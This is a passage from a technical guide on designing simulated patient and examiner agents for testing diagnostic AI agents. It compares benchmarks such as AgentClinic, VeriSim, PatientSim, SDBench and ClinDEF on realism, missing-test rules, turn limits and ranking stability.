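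Even a patient agent that plays its assigned role may not make the case much harder. In AgentClinic's example of self-diagnosis bias, the patient says that he has had no fever, weight loss or night sweats, and then adds that what he has read points to cancer. The doctor agent gets a full answer and can ignore the rest, whereas a distrustful real patient might have said much less.

After each consultation, the researchers asked GPT-4 patient agents to rate their confidence in the doctor's assessment, their willingness to follow the treatment and their willingness to return, each from 1 to 10. Self-diagnosis bias lowered confidence by 4.7 points. Implicit biases lowered all three ratings, most when the patient had learned that the doctor went to a low-ranked medical school. One such patient gave a 2 for willingness to return and cited the school as the reason. This is weak evidence of how real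 patients respond to doctors, because the prompt had told the agent not to trust its doctor. But it does show that the instruction affected GPT-4, which expressed distrust when asked for a rating even though the conversation itself contained little sign of it.

A builder who wants to test a doctor agent with biased patients should therefore first check whether people can tell, from the transcripts alone, which patients had a bias prompt.

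### Vaguer and more forgetful patients

VeriSim, by Mansouri and colleagues, makes the patient agent harder to understand in ways the builder can set and measure. It defines six communication problems, each with a level from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory | Cannot say when the pain started |
| Health literacy | Calls diabetes "sugar" |
| Emotional state | Is sure that it must be a heart attack |
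| Communication style | Rambles about other things when asked a direct question |
| Social and cultural barriers | Denies drinking until the doctor asks with some empathy |
| Cognitive processing | Has read online that it is definitely lupus |

A model told to be confused may also invent symptoms, so VeriSim checks each answer before the doctor agent sees it. One model writes the answer without knowing the diagnosis. A second step splits the answer into single medical claims and looks up the five closest entries for each in a database containing a large medical vocabulary and the patient's own record. A language model then decides whether each claim fits that record. For example, a patient who takes medicine for high blood pressure and does not have diabetes may mention his "blood pressure pill" but not a "diabetes pill". When the check finds an invented claim, the first model rewrites the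 answer, up to twice.

The check is more lenient than AI Hospital's. A patient whose pain began three days ago may say it started "maybe last week", because a vague or mistaken date is part of the memory problem. But the patient may not add a disease, a drug or a symptom.

Without any check, the rate of invented symptoms was 24.2%. Telling the model to stick to the facts reduced it to 17.8%, and the full system reduced it to 6.7%. The database check is thus much more effective than asking the model to be careful, but it still missed about one in ten inventions in a test on 200 claims that experts had labelled.

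The researchers then had seven openly available models diagnose 300 patients from a synthetic collection and from American emergency records. In the noisy version, each patient had two of the six problems at levels 1 to 3.

| Doctor model | Clean patients | Noisy patients | Longer consultations by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 35.3% |
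| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55.1% |

Every model scored 15 to 25 points lower when patients communicated poorly, and the small models lost the most. The medical models Meditron, OpenBioLLM and BioMistral lost about as much as general models of the same size. The order of the larger models barely changed, so testing only with patients who communicate clearly would have put the same model first, but would have greatly overstated how well it does with patients who don't.

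In 43.6% of the failures, a rambling or anxious answer led the doctor agent to pursue the wrong disease. In 38.2%, the agent did not clarify an everyday term such as "sugar problems". In the rest, it settled on a diagnosis too soon. Better questions could prevent these mistakes. But the noisy patients also withheld information deliberately, and no physicians diagnosed them for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop of 15 to 25 points a good doctor would have avoided. The noise levels also do not reflect how common each problem is in a real clinic, so the drop applies to this particular mixture. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may cope better.

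PatientSim, which Kyung and colleagues introduced in 2025, varies patients' language skills, personality, memory and level of confusion. A patient with poor language skills answers in fragments, and a distrustful one hesitates to share information. Won and colleagues found that these simulated patients still described their symptoms in more detail than real patients usually do, so they told the patient agent to be less specific about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse. They also adjusted the personalities so that a talkative patient, for example, may hide missing details behind a long and largely irrelevant answer.

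Three physicians read 41 conversations to test whether the vaguer patient was more realistic. Each conversation had two versions of the patient's last reply, one from the original PatientSim and one from the vaguer patient, and the physicians did not know which was which. They preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the two as comparable in 29.3%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages correspond to about 19 conversations against 10, with 12 ties, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The physicians hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.06 on a standard measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance. The score rose to 0.48 when Won and colleagues counted only firm judgements in areas where the physicians felt confident. The comparison also covered only one reply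 per conversation. When two physicians read ten whole conversations with the vaguer patient, they found the vagueness plausible but noticed other faults. Some patients suddenly revealed an important symptom late on, and some suggested their own diagnosis, such as a link to an earlier blood clot.

Vagueness does not seem to have made the patient agent less truthful. Three people compared 265 replies with the patient profiles and found that only two (0.75%) contradicted them. Mansouri and colleagues argue that PatientSim and similar systems cannot guarantee that replies will be consistent with the profiles, because they rely on prompts alone.

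They make the same objection to EvoPatient, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues. Its patient and doctor agents learn together from many consultations, so that both the questions and the answers improve. This saves builders from writing ever longer prompts, but the two agents may adapt to each other and settle into a style unlike any real patient's.

### Comparing patient agents with people

Researchers can test how realistic a patient agent is by asking people and models the same questions and comparing the answers, instead of relying on experts' impressions. Two groups did this in 2026.

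Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues started from 21 recorded interviews in which people acted as patients with breathing problems. They wrote a patient profile from each interview and gave it to ten models. They then asked each model the original clinician's questions in order, 1,095 in all, so the models answered the same questions as the actors.

Most models said much the same things as the actors, but in a different style. The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, at 11.8 and 13.2, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. The wordiness reported in AgentClinic is therefore a much bigger problem with some models than others. A builder can largely avoid it by choosing a different simulator model, but that choice also changes the doctor agent's score. All ten models used fewer fillers and hesitations than the actors, and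 a more varied vocabulary.

The models' answers also stuck too closely to the questions. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the question before it. On one of their two scales, the actors scored 0.60 and the models between 0.67 and 0.73. AI Hospital counted 100% relevance as a success in its check, but people wander off the question a little. A doctor agent that has only questioned patients who stay on topic has had no practice in bringing a patient back to the question.

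The models also sounded more emotional than the actors. A program that labels emotions in text classed 69.3% of the actors' answers as neutral, about 18 percentage points more than the models', and found more fear, disgust and sadness in the models' answers. The labels are crude, since the program also found disgust in 13.5% of the actors' answers, perhaps because many of them were describing phlegm. The researchers did not check their measures against clinicians' judgements, and actors are only a substitute for patients.

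*The Average Patient* (2026) compares models' answers to psychiatric questionnaires with those of real people. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The researchers told 17 models how severely depressed they were and had them fill in the questionnaire. They then compared the models' answers with those of 41,714 American adults, matching people and models by total score.

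Matching by total makes it possible to see how differently patients can be ill. Suppose one person scores 3 on sleep, appetite and tiredness and 0 on everything else, while another scores 1 on all nine items. Both have a total of 9. The study measures the variety among patients with total t as the average difference between two of them, X and X′, added up over the items:

D(t) = E[ Σₖ |Xₖ − X′ₖ| ]

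For the two people in the example, the difference is 3 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 12.

Nearly all the models answered like the second person. When their totals were between 15 and 24, they reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of their responses, whereas 47% to 62% of real people with the same totals did. Real people answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, and the models did so for at most 4.5%. Responses from two real people differed three to nine times as much as two responses from the same model. The models also exaggerated their symptoms. When they were told that they were mildly depressed, their median total was 12, which is above the mild range's upper limit of 9.

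Acting itself does not explain this. In another dataset, students pretended to suffer from the effects of an injury to get a discount on their tuition fees. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. For models playing an injured student, this ratio never exceeded 0.37. The groups were small, with 39 pretenders and 69 injured students, but the gap is wide.

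Clinicians who rate one transcript at a time will miss this fault, because a depressed patient who has every symptom to a moderate degree is believable. The fault becomes visible only when several patients in a row have them all. Realism ratings can also miss invented facts. In VeriSim, the patients without a fact check invented the most symptoms and received the highest realism score, 4.18 out of 5, against 4.05 for the fully checked version. The difference is small, but it suggests that inventing symptoms does not make a patient less convincing.

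Uniform patients make some doctor agents look better than they are. In the same study, a program interviewed simulated patients and recorded which symptoms they had. Patients who were given only a severity level had almost every symptom, so a program that reported every symptom as present would have done just as well. When the patients were given real people's symptom profiles, 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. The interviewing program was then correct on 96% to 98% of symptoms, while one that always answered "present" would have been correct on only 81%.

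Patient agents in the main simulated clinics are closer to this second group, since each has a case file with its own symptoms, but they are still likely to be more alike than real patients. Even with a real profile, the interviews preserved only half to two thirds of the original variety, partly because the patient agents made mild symptoms sound worse. When a profile listed a symptom as present on several days, human raters who read the interview scored it higher in 75% of cases. A doctor agent will have more trouble deciding which of five complaints matters most if all five sound equally bad. Builders can check for this problem by having someone fill in the symptom part of a few dozen case files from the transcripts alone, then comparing them with the originals.

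## Deciding what the examiner agent returns

A doctor agent is less likely to recover from an examiner agent's mistake than from a patient agent's, because it can discount what an anxious patient says but has little reason to doubt a blood test. The hardest decision for a builder is what the examiner agent should return when the doctor agent orders a sensible test that the original patient never had.

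### AI Hospital's two-step examiner

In AI Hospital, the examiner agent receives each test request from the patient agent. It runs on GPT-3.5 and handles the request in two steps, each with its own prompt.

The examiner agent first plays a hospital receptionist and lists the specific tests that the request names. Fan and colleagues put two examples in the prompt for this step. In one, a patient recounts the findings of two lung scans and adds that the doctor advises a biopsy, and the agent should list only the lung biopsy. In the other, a patient asks for results without naming a test, and the agent should output "None". A second prompt then gives the agent the test results from the record. The agent looks up each test on its list and reports the result, or reports no abnormalities if the record lacks the test. Clever wording is unlikely to extract results at the receptionist step, because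 that prompt contains none.

Fan and colleagues tried 50 vague requests, such as one for the most recent examination details, and the examiner agent refused them all. With 50 attempts, the true refusal rate could still be as low as 93%. But a request that names twenty tests at once would pass, because each test is specific. Tests in most simulated clinics are free, instant and harmless, so a builder needs some other limit on them. AgentClinic counts each test request as one of the doctor agent's turns, and ClinDEF allows one test per turn.

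The medical students who checked the patient agent also checked whether the examiner agent understood each request and returned the matching result. Each model that played the doctor made 56 to 68 requests, and the examiner agent handled 98.2% to 100% of them correctly, with three mistakes in 242 requests overall. The lookup therefore works, but the students would presumably have counted a reply of "no abnormalities" for a missing test as correct, because it follows the agent's instructions.

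### A normal result for a test that nobody did

Schmidgall and colleagues chose nearly the same rule for AgentClinic. They tell the agent in its prompt that it "can respond with Normal Readings" when its data lack the result. This is usually harmless. A man with a blood clot in his lungs probably has a normal thyroid, so a normal thyroid test is a fair guess. The rule is harmful when the missing test would have revealed the disease.

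AgentClinic's sample patient, the 45-year-old man with chest pain, has such a clot. His file contains a normal heart tracing, a clear chest X-ray, a normal troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), a raised D-dimer (a blood marker that often rises with a clot) and the CT scan that reveals the clot. Suppose a doctor agent sees the raised D-dimer, suspects a clot and orders a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares where air and blood reach in the lungs. Doctors use this scan as an alternative to the CT scan, and it works well when the chest X-ray is clear. The file doesn't include one, so the examiner agent reports normal readings.

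A sound doctor takes that result seriously, because it changes the odds of a clot:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(normal scan | clot) / P(normal scan | no clot)

Suppose the doctor agent puts the probability of a clot at 50% before the scan. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that 2% of patients with a clot have a normal scan, compared with 60% of patients without one. A normal result then lowers the odds of a clot from 1:1 to 1:30, and the probability from 50% to about 3%. But the examiner agent would have reported a normal scan whether or not the patient had a clot, which the doctor agent has no way of knowing. Both probabilities in the formula are therefore 100%, so the result carries no information and the doctor agent should still put the probability at 50%.

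The doctor agent therefore looks for another explanation. The man smokes, has high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and has chest tightness that started on a walk and eases when he sits down. All of this fits angina, so the agent makes that diagnosis and fails the case, although a careless agent that guessed a clot from the D-dimer alone would have passed.

The same rule can also hide results that are in the file. If the examiner agent does not match "EKG" to the electrocardiogram in the file, it will treat the test as missing and report an abnormal heart tracing as normal.

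### Saying that the result is unavailable

The examiner can instead say that no result is available. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried this while developing SDBench, a test built from 304 difficult cases published at length in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In early trials, physicians and models often asked for details that the published case did not mention, and the program answered "Not Available". The researchers found that this answer hinted to the doctor that the question would not lead to the diagnosis. It also discouraged reasonable approaches that the original doctors had not taken.

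With this rule, the doctor agent in the clot example would learn that the lung scan was unavailable, order the CT scan instead and solve the case. But the agent could also use the pattern of replies to infer what the original doctors suspected. If heart and lung tests return results while liver and thyroid tests are unavailable, the doctors probably suspected the heart or the lungs. An agent could exploit this by ordering tests until one returns a result.

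Nori and colleagues did not measure how much the hints helped. Even so, "unavailable" is probably the better of the two simple rules, because a hint makes a case somewhat too easy, while a false normal result can make it unsolvable for an agent that reasons well.

### Inventing a plausible result

When a test lacks data, ClinDEF's examiner agent writes a result based on an encyclopedia's description of the disease, the patient's information and the model's own medical knowledge. If the disease is a lung clot and the doctor agent orders a ventilation-perfusion scan, the report should show an area of lung that air reaches but blood does not. The agent reports tests unrelated to the disease as normal.

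Such results may be too neat, like ClinDEF's patients. Suppose a real test detects a disease in 80% of the patients who have it. An examiner agent working from an encyclopedia entry will probably return a positive result for nearly all of them, so the doctor agent rarely has to recover from a test that missed the disease. False positives will be rare too, because unrelated tests come back normal. The doctor agent can therefore do well by ordering one test for each disease it suspects until a result is abnormal. The clinicians who reviewed ClinDEF's cases might not have objected to this, because Tang and colleagues asked them whether the replies matched the disease's characteristic features.

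A designer can restrict the examiner agent to describing numerical results as normal, elevated or reduced. This prevents it from inventing impossible values, but it spares the doctor agent from having to recognise which results are abnormal. It also hides how abnormal they are, which matters for a test such as troponin, where a slight rise and a hundredfold rise can have different causes.

Each reply also carries a positive or negative tag, and one example in the prompt tags a normal heart tracing as positive. This may be a mistake, or the tag may mean that the test is relevant to the disease, as it does in the patient agent's prompt. If it means relevance, a doctor agent that saw the tag would learn that the test was relevant even when the result was normal. A builder who uses such tags for scoring should remove them before the doctor agent reads the reply.

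Invented results may also vary with the simulator model, though the choice of simulator hardly affects which doctor model ranks highest. Tang and colleagues ran the same cases with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the patient and examiner agents, then ranked 15 doctor models by accuracy. The rankings had correlations of 0.946 to 0.964, and the top four doctor models kept their places. But all three simulator models worked from the same kind of disease description, so the comparison can't show whether their results were too neat.

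### The SDBench gatekeeper

Nori and colleagues also replaced "Not Available" with invented findings, but their agent has more information, including the whole published case and its final diagnosis. In their benchmark, SDBench, a single "gatekeeper" running on o4-mini answers questions about the patient and returns test results. It follows rules that physicians devised, so it refuses vague requests, does not interpret results and withholds scans until the doctor agent orders them. If a finding would identify the disease by itself, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the doctor agent requests the exact test for it. If the case lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes one up that fits the rest of the case, and the doctor agent cannot tell that it is invented.

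Nori and colleagues print one consultation in which they marked every reply as real or synthetic. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. Twelve of the gatekeeper's 21 replies to questions and test orders are synthetic.

The doctor agent first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The gatekeeper invented a normal value. The doctor agent then decided that the most likely diagnosis was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. It ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test on the biopsy tissue. The gatekeeper invented a biopsy report and X-rays typical of Erdheim-Chester disease. Only the genetic result was real, but the diagnosis was correct.

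One invented result turned the doctor agent away from its first theory, and two more supported the right one. A real patient with Erdheim-Chester disease would probably have produced similar results, and the real genetic test was strong evidence. But real results are sometimes misleading, and an agent that knows the answer has no reason to invent misleading ones. The doctor agent had also predicted what the biopsy and X-rays would show if it was right, in the same message that ordered them, and the invented results matched. If the gatekeeper read that message, it could have copied the prediction, so a builder should pass only the name of the test to the gatekeeper.

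A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and synthetic, for improper disclosures, such as interpretations or findings from tests that nobody had ordered. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. The review is therefore better evidence that the gatekeeper avoids such disclosures than that its invented results are accurate.

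The printed consultation also shows how a doctor agent can get scan results without ordering any scans. The doctor agent asked the patient whether she had had any scans in the past few months and what they had found, and the gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI. AI Hospital's examiner agent refuses requests much like this one. A real doctor would read old reports, so the gatekeeper's answer is not wrong, but a builder has to decide which results already exist when the consultation begins.

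An agent that invents results during the consultation may also give different doctor agents different results for the same test. The builder can prevent this by storing each invented result in the case file and reusing it, much as MedAgentSim stores the test results of its invented patients. Better still, a physician can write results for each case's main alternative tests in advance, including an occasional misleading result. The examiner agent can then report unrelated tests as normal with much less risk.

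### Incomplete panels

Doctors order many blood tests as panels, which are groups of measurements from one sample. The three clinicians who rated AgentClinic's conversations gave the examiner agent 6.3 out of 10 for realism and noted that it sometimes left out values. In one case, it returned only two values from a blood count. It also left out the levels of two clotting factors that doctors measure when they suspect haemophilia.

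A partial panel of test results can give away the diagnosis. Exam questions mention only some of a panel's values, often because those values matter, so a doctor agent that receives two out of a dozen or so gets a hint about the diagnosis. It may also lack a value it needs. A rule for missing tests may not help, because the file includes the panel even though some of its values are missing.

Cases based on hospital records have fuller panels, but these can also contain errors. In a sample conversation from AgentClinic, the doctor agent orders a basic metabolic panel, which normally includes glucose and calcium. The reply omits both and includes liver values that do not belong to the panel. In the SDBench case of the 63-year-old woman, the doctor agent ordered a blood count to look for a shortage of blood cells, but the gatekeeper returned results for white cells and not for red cells or platelets.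 Builders can avoid both faults by listing the contents of each common panel and filling the gaps before testing the AI.

### Describing images or showing them

ClinDEF describes scans in words, so it cannot test whether the doctor agent can read an image. In MedAgentSim, a separate image model, usually LLaVA 1.5, helps the doctor models read images. Almansoori and colleagues praise LLaVA's descriptive reports of X-rays and MRI scans, but if LLaVA misreads an image, the error may be counted against the doctor model.

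AgentClinic can show the doctor agent an image at the start or only on request. Schmidgall and colleagues compared the two options on their 120 journal cases.

| Doctor model | Image at the start | Image on request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.0% | 6.1% |

All four models did slightly worse when they had to request the image, but only by two or three patients each. For GPT-4, the 95% confidence intervals are 21% to 33% and 20% to 31%, so they overlap almost completely. Having to request the image seems to make little difference. However, the researchers did not run the cases without any image, so the images may have hardly helped in either condition.

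How the doctor agent receives an image should depend on the kind of image. A doctor sees a rash on a patient's face without asking, but has to order an X-ray. Many of the journal's images show skin or other visible signs, so withholding all of them until the doctor agent asks makes the simulation less realistic.

### Checks for a builder

Most faults in an examiner agent are easy to find before any doctor model takes the test:

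- Order every test in the case files under its common names and abbreviations, and have a program compare the replies with the stored values. If 300 replies contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%.
- Order the same missing test in several separate runs, and check that the results agree with one another and with the rest of the case.
- Try to get results without ordering a test, both with vague requests and with questions about earlier scans.
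- If the agent invents results, have it produce a hundred for a test that is known to miss one patient in five. If all hundred are positive, the results are too neat.
- Give a model only the list of which tests returned a result and which did not, and see how often it can name the disease.
- Run the cases without test results. When Almansoori and colleagues added measurements to their baseline, Llama 3.3 solved five more of 106 cases and Mistral solved two more. A gain that small suggests that the patient's history gives away most of the answers, or that the doctor agent makes poor use of the tests.
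- Record every request for a missing test during a trial run, and have a physician mark the ones that could have revealed the reference diagnosis. Then run those cases again with a different rule for missing tests. If the doctor models change places, the ranking depends partly on the rule.

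## Running the consultation

Once the case files and agents are ready, a program passes messages between the agents and determines when the consultation ends. Its rules can change a score as much as the choice of doctor model can. In AgentClinic, lowering the turn limit alone halved GPT-4's score.

### The loop in ClinDEF

Tang and colleagues write out ClinDEF's loop in symbols. The history after turn t contains everything the agents have said so far:

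H_t = (u₁, u₂, …, u_t)

The patient agent opens with u₁, its main complaint. At each later turn, the doctor agent reads the history and returns an action a and its content o:

(a_t, o_t) = A_D(H_{t−1}), where a_t is Ask, Test or Diag

An Ask comes with a question q, a Test with a test request r, and a Diag with the name of a disease. The action determines who replies:

u_t = A_P(q_t | C) after Ask, A_E(r_t | C) after Test, End after Diag

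Here A_P is the patient agent, A_E the examiner agent and C the case file. The program adds the request and the reply to the history:

H_t = H_{t−1} ⊕ (o_t, u_t)

The consultation ends when the doctor agent gives a diagnosis or reaches the 15-turn limit. Reaching the limit without a diagnosis counts as a failure.

With an efficient doctor agent, the invented patient with Graves' disease might need four turns:

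| Turn | What the doctor agent reads | Its action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | None | The patient agent complains of a racing heart |
| 2 | The complaint | Ask about changes in weight | The patient agent reports weight loss despite a larger appetite |
| 3 | The complaint, the question and the answer | Test for thyroid antibodies | The examiner agent reports a raised level |
| 4 | All of the above | Diag: Graves' disease | The program ends the consultation |

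The program sends the whole history at every turn because a language model keeps no memory between calls. The patient agent needs the history too, but ClinDEF's printed patient prompt has a place for the disease description and the current question and none for earlier answers. The agent is also instructed to improvise when its information runs out, so if it invents a starting date for its headaches at turn 3, it may invent a different one at turn 9.

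The published pseudocode also contains mistakes that a builder would need to fix. Followed literally, it makes the doctor agent choose its first action from an empty history, without the patient's complaint. It also stores the type of each action instead of its content, and allows 14 actions instead of 15.

### Who carries the messages

ClinDEF's doctor agent tags each message, and the program uses the tag to decide where to send it. AgentClinic works in much the same way. A message containing "Request Test" goes to the examiner agent, one containing "Diagnosis Ready" ends the consultation, and any other message goes to the patient agent.

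In AI Hospital, the patient agent's rules require it to pass messages between the doctor and examiner agents. This lets the doctor agent talk normally, without tags, but test results must go through the patient agent, which is told to be as brief as possible. If it shortens a long blood report, the doctor agent may miss a value it needs.

Because the patient agent also ends the session, it has to distinguish a final diagnosis from a suspicion. A doctor agent that says "this may be gastritis, but I'd like to look at your stomach first" has not given its final diagnosis. ClinDEF avoids this problem by ending the consultation only on an explicit Diag action. Fan and colleagues have the doctor agent write a summary report after every consultation, so even a consultation that reaches the limit produces an answer to grade.

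### Messages in the wrong format

Tags work only if the doctor model writes them correctly. If it names Graves' disease without the required tag, a simple program will treat the diagnosis as another remark to the patient and continue the consultation until the turns run out.

Fan and colleagues left most specialised medical models out of their comparison because medical training had made them worse at following instructions. They also found that complicated prompts led some doctor models to write the patient's lines as well as their own. The final doctor prompt has five short rules.

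Newer models may still have trouble using a simulated clinic's commands. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with typed commands for ordering tests and recording the diagnosis. DeepSeek-v4-pro asked about 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians considered essential, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but recorded a correct diagnosis in only 29.4% of cases, against 90.7% for Opus 5.5. When DeepSeek received all the patient's details at once, its diagnosis was correct in 63.9% of cases. It may have struggled more with the commands than with the medicine, though this can't be determined from the scores alone.

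The program can answer a malformed message with an error notice and allow one more attempt. The results should include the number of consultations that failed because of format errors alongside the score, because a hospital could fix those errors with better software, but not poor medical reasoning.

### The turn limit

A limit on the number of questions prevents endless consultations and keeps costs down. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets one because models that ask about everything would otherwise score higher on a test that gives marks for every topic covered.

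Schmidgall and colleagues tried five limits with GPT-4 as the doctor:

| Turn limit | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

The drop in accuracy below 20 turns is far too large to be chance, but part of it comes from consultations in which GPT-4 gave no diagnosis. If GPT-4 left about half of its consultations unfinished and was still right in 52% of the others, it would score about 25%. The low score after ten turns therefore does not show how much GPT-4 knew by then.

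The researchers suggest that accuracy falls above 20 turns because long conversations are hard for a model to process. This explanation only works if GPT-4 used the extra turns, since a doctor agent that stopped at turn 18 would process the same conversation under any limit of 20 or more. GPT-4 therefore seems to have stopped late, if anything. But AgentClinic's prompt tells the doctor agent how many questions it may ask, so a higher limit may also have changed its behaviour from the start. The nine-point drop could also be due to chance. With 215 patients, a gap that large would appear about one time in sixteen if the limit made no difference.

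Current models show no such loss. Fang and colleagues raised the step limit from 32 to 45, then to 60, and finally removed it. They counted a case as a success only if the model made the right diagnosis and completed all the required questions and actions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28%, 34%, 32% and 36% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 34%, 36%, 40% and 38%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20%, 26%, 22% and 26%. These gains are small at best, since two percentage points represent one of the 50 cases. A separate limit of ten messages to the patient stayed in place, so the models could use the extra steps only for tests and other commands.

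Limits on consultation length are hard to compare across simulated clinics because the clinics count different things. ClinDEF allows one question per turn, whereas Nori and colleagues allow several. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) does not count the patient's opening complaint.

Clinics also differ in what happens when a consultation reaches its turn limit. Won and colleagues count an unfinished consultation as a failure, as ClinDEF does, but allow 50 turns because 91% of their patient profiles contain fewer than 50 separate pieces of information. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the patient agent stops giving information after ten turns and the doctor agent must diagnose with what it has. KlinikeBench also makes the doctor agent diagnose at the limit. Requiring a diagnosis is usually the better rule, provided the builder records which diagnoses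 the program forced.

### Stopping too early

ClinDEF's turn limit hardly affects most consultations. Its 15 doctor models averaged 3.9 to 8.3 turns, about a quarter to a half of the limit. Tang and colleagues count the turns needed to reach a correct diagnosis, so the averages may leave out long consultations that failed. Even so, a higher limit would probably help these models little. Their mistakes must come mainly from stopping too soon, asking the wrong questions or misjudging the answers.

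Doctors call the first of these premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define it as committing to a conclusion before enough information is available. When they removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, five leading models still chose a wrong answer 55% to 81% of the time. A model that does this is also likely to name a disease too early in a consultation.

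*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) measures how much ending a consultation too early harms diagnosis. For each case, annotators marked the first turn at which the evidence was sufficient to pick the correct disease from ten candidates. When a model had stopped before that point and answered wrongly, the researchers gave it the missing evidence. It then ranked the correct disease first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, so many of the errors were avoidable.

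But making a doctor agent continue does not guarantee it will find the missing evidence. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated patients with up to four conditions at once. The study made GPT-5.6 continue past the point where it would have stopped, up to 20 questions. It then averaged 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. The two results are compatible because the models in the first experiment were given useful evidence, while GPT-5.6 had to come up with the right questions itself.

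To find out why a doctor agent gave a wrong diagnosis, a builder can save the history it has taken when it stops asking questions, add the facts it missed from the case file and ask for a new diagnosis. If the new diagnosis is correct, the agent lacked information. In a second version of the test, the agent must instead ask ten more questions itself. If its diagnosis is still wrong, it does not know what to ask.

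### The choice of simulator model

Schmidgall and colleagues also kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the model that played the patient. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. This may be because, in the transcripts, the GPT-4 patient more often volunteered extra information, while the GPT-3.5 patient tended to repeat the question.

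In ClinDEF, by contrast, changing the simulator model barely affected the ranking of the doctor models. Both findings can be true, because a more talkative patient can help every doctor agent. Suppose that the score of doctor i with simulator j is the sum of three parts:

score(i, j) = sᵢ + eⱼ + xᵢⱼ

Here s is the doctor's skill, e is how easy the simulator makes the cases, and x is any special advantage or disadvantage of that particular pair. The gap between doctors i and k is then:

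score(i, j) − score(k, j) = (sᵢ − sₖ) + (xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)

The ease of the cases cancels out, so a new simulator can shift every score by ten points without changing the ranking, as long as the pair effects are smaller than the differences in skill.

In AgentClinic, both doctor models scored lower when GPT-3.5 played the patient instead of GPT-4. GPT-4's score as the doctor fell from 52% to 48%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 38% to 37%. GPT-4 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 14 points to 11.

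The case text can have the same effect as the simulator. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), diagnosis was much easier from the usual benchmark text than from the information available when the patient first arrived, but six doctor agents ranked in nearly the same order with both.

A high rank correlation can still hide changes that matter to someone choosing between similar models. For n models whose ranks differ by d between two simulators, the usual formula is:

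ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ClinDEF ranked 15 models with each of three simulators, and the lowest rank correlation between any two simulators was 0.946. At that correlation, the squared changes in rank add up to 30. Seven models kept the same rank with all three simulators, so the other eight typically moved about two places each between those two simulators. Rankings are also easier to preserve when the models differ widely, and accuracy in ClinDEF ranged from 48% to 73%.

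Rankings of similar models are less stable. Fang and colleagues compared eight strong models on 50 cases. GPT-6 Astra came first when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient, but Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for first when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. This could be a pair effect, with Claude models doing better with a Claude patient. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect a similar effect, since models can recognise and prefer their own text. But each new patient model also required new conversations, so the change in first place may be due to chance.

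Kesmen and colleagues chose a patient model that answered from the record without inventing findings or naming the diagnosis, then used it with every doctor model. They argue that because the patient is fixed, it cannot explain differences between doctors. Using the same patient does prevent some doctors from getting easier cases, but that patient may still suit one doctor model better than another. A builder who wants to publish a ranking should therefore repeat at least part of the test with a patient model from another company.

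### Repeated runs and reproducible scores

Language models generate words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. ClinDEF sets it to zero, so the model always uses the most likely next word. The output of models run on a company's servers can still vary slightly, and small differences grow during a consultation, because a reworded question may get a different answer and lead to a different test. KlinikeBench sets the patient agent's temperature to 0.7, which makes its answers more varied, and runs each case once per model.

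One run is not enough to rank models with similar scores. On the full KlinikeBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 28.8%, a difference of two cases out of 333. Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra at the standard limit in the turn-limit experiment, which used 50 cases, but GPT-6 Astra came first with the same patient model in the comparison of patient models, which also used 50.

More runs help only up to a point. With n cases and r runs of each, the uncertainty of the average score has two parts:

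variance = σ²_cases / n + σ²_runs / (n × r)

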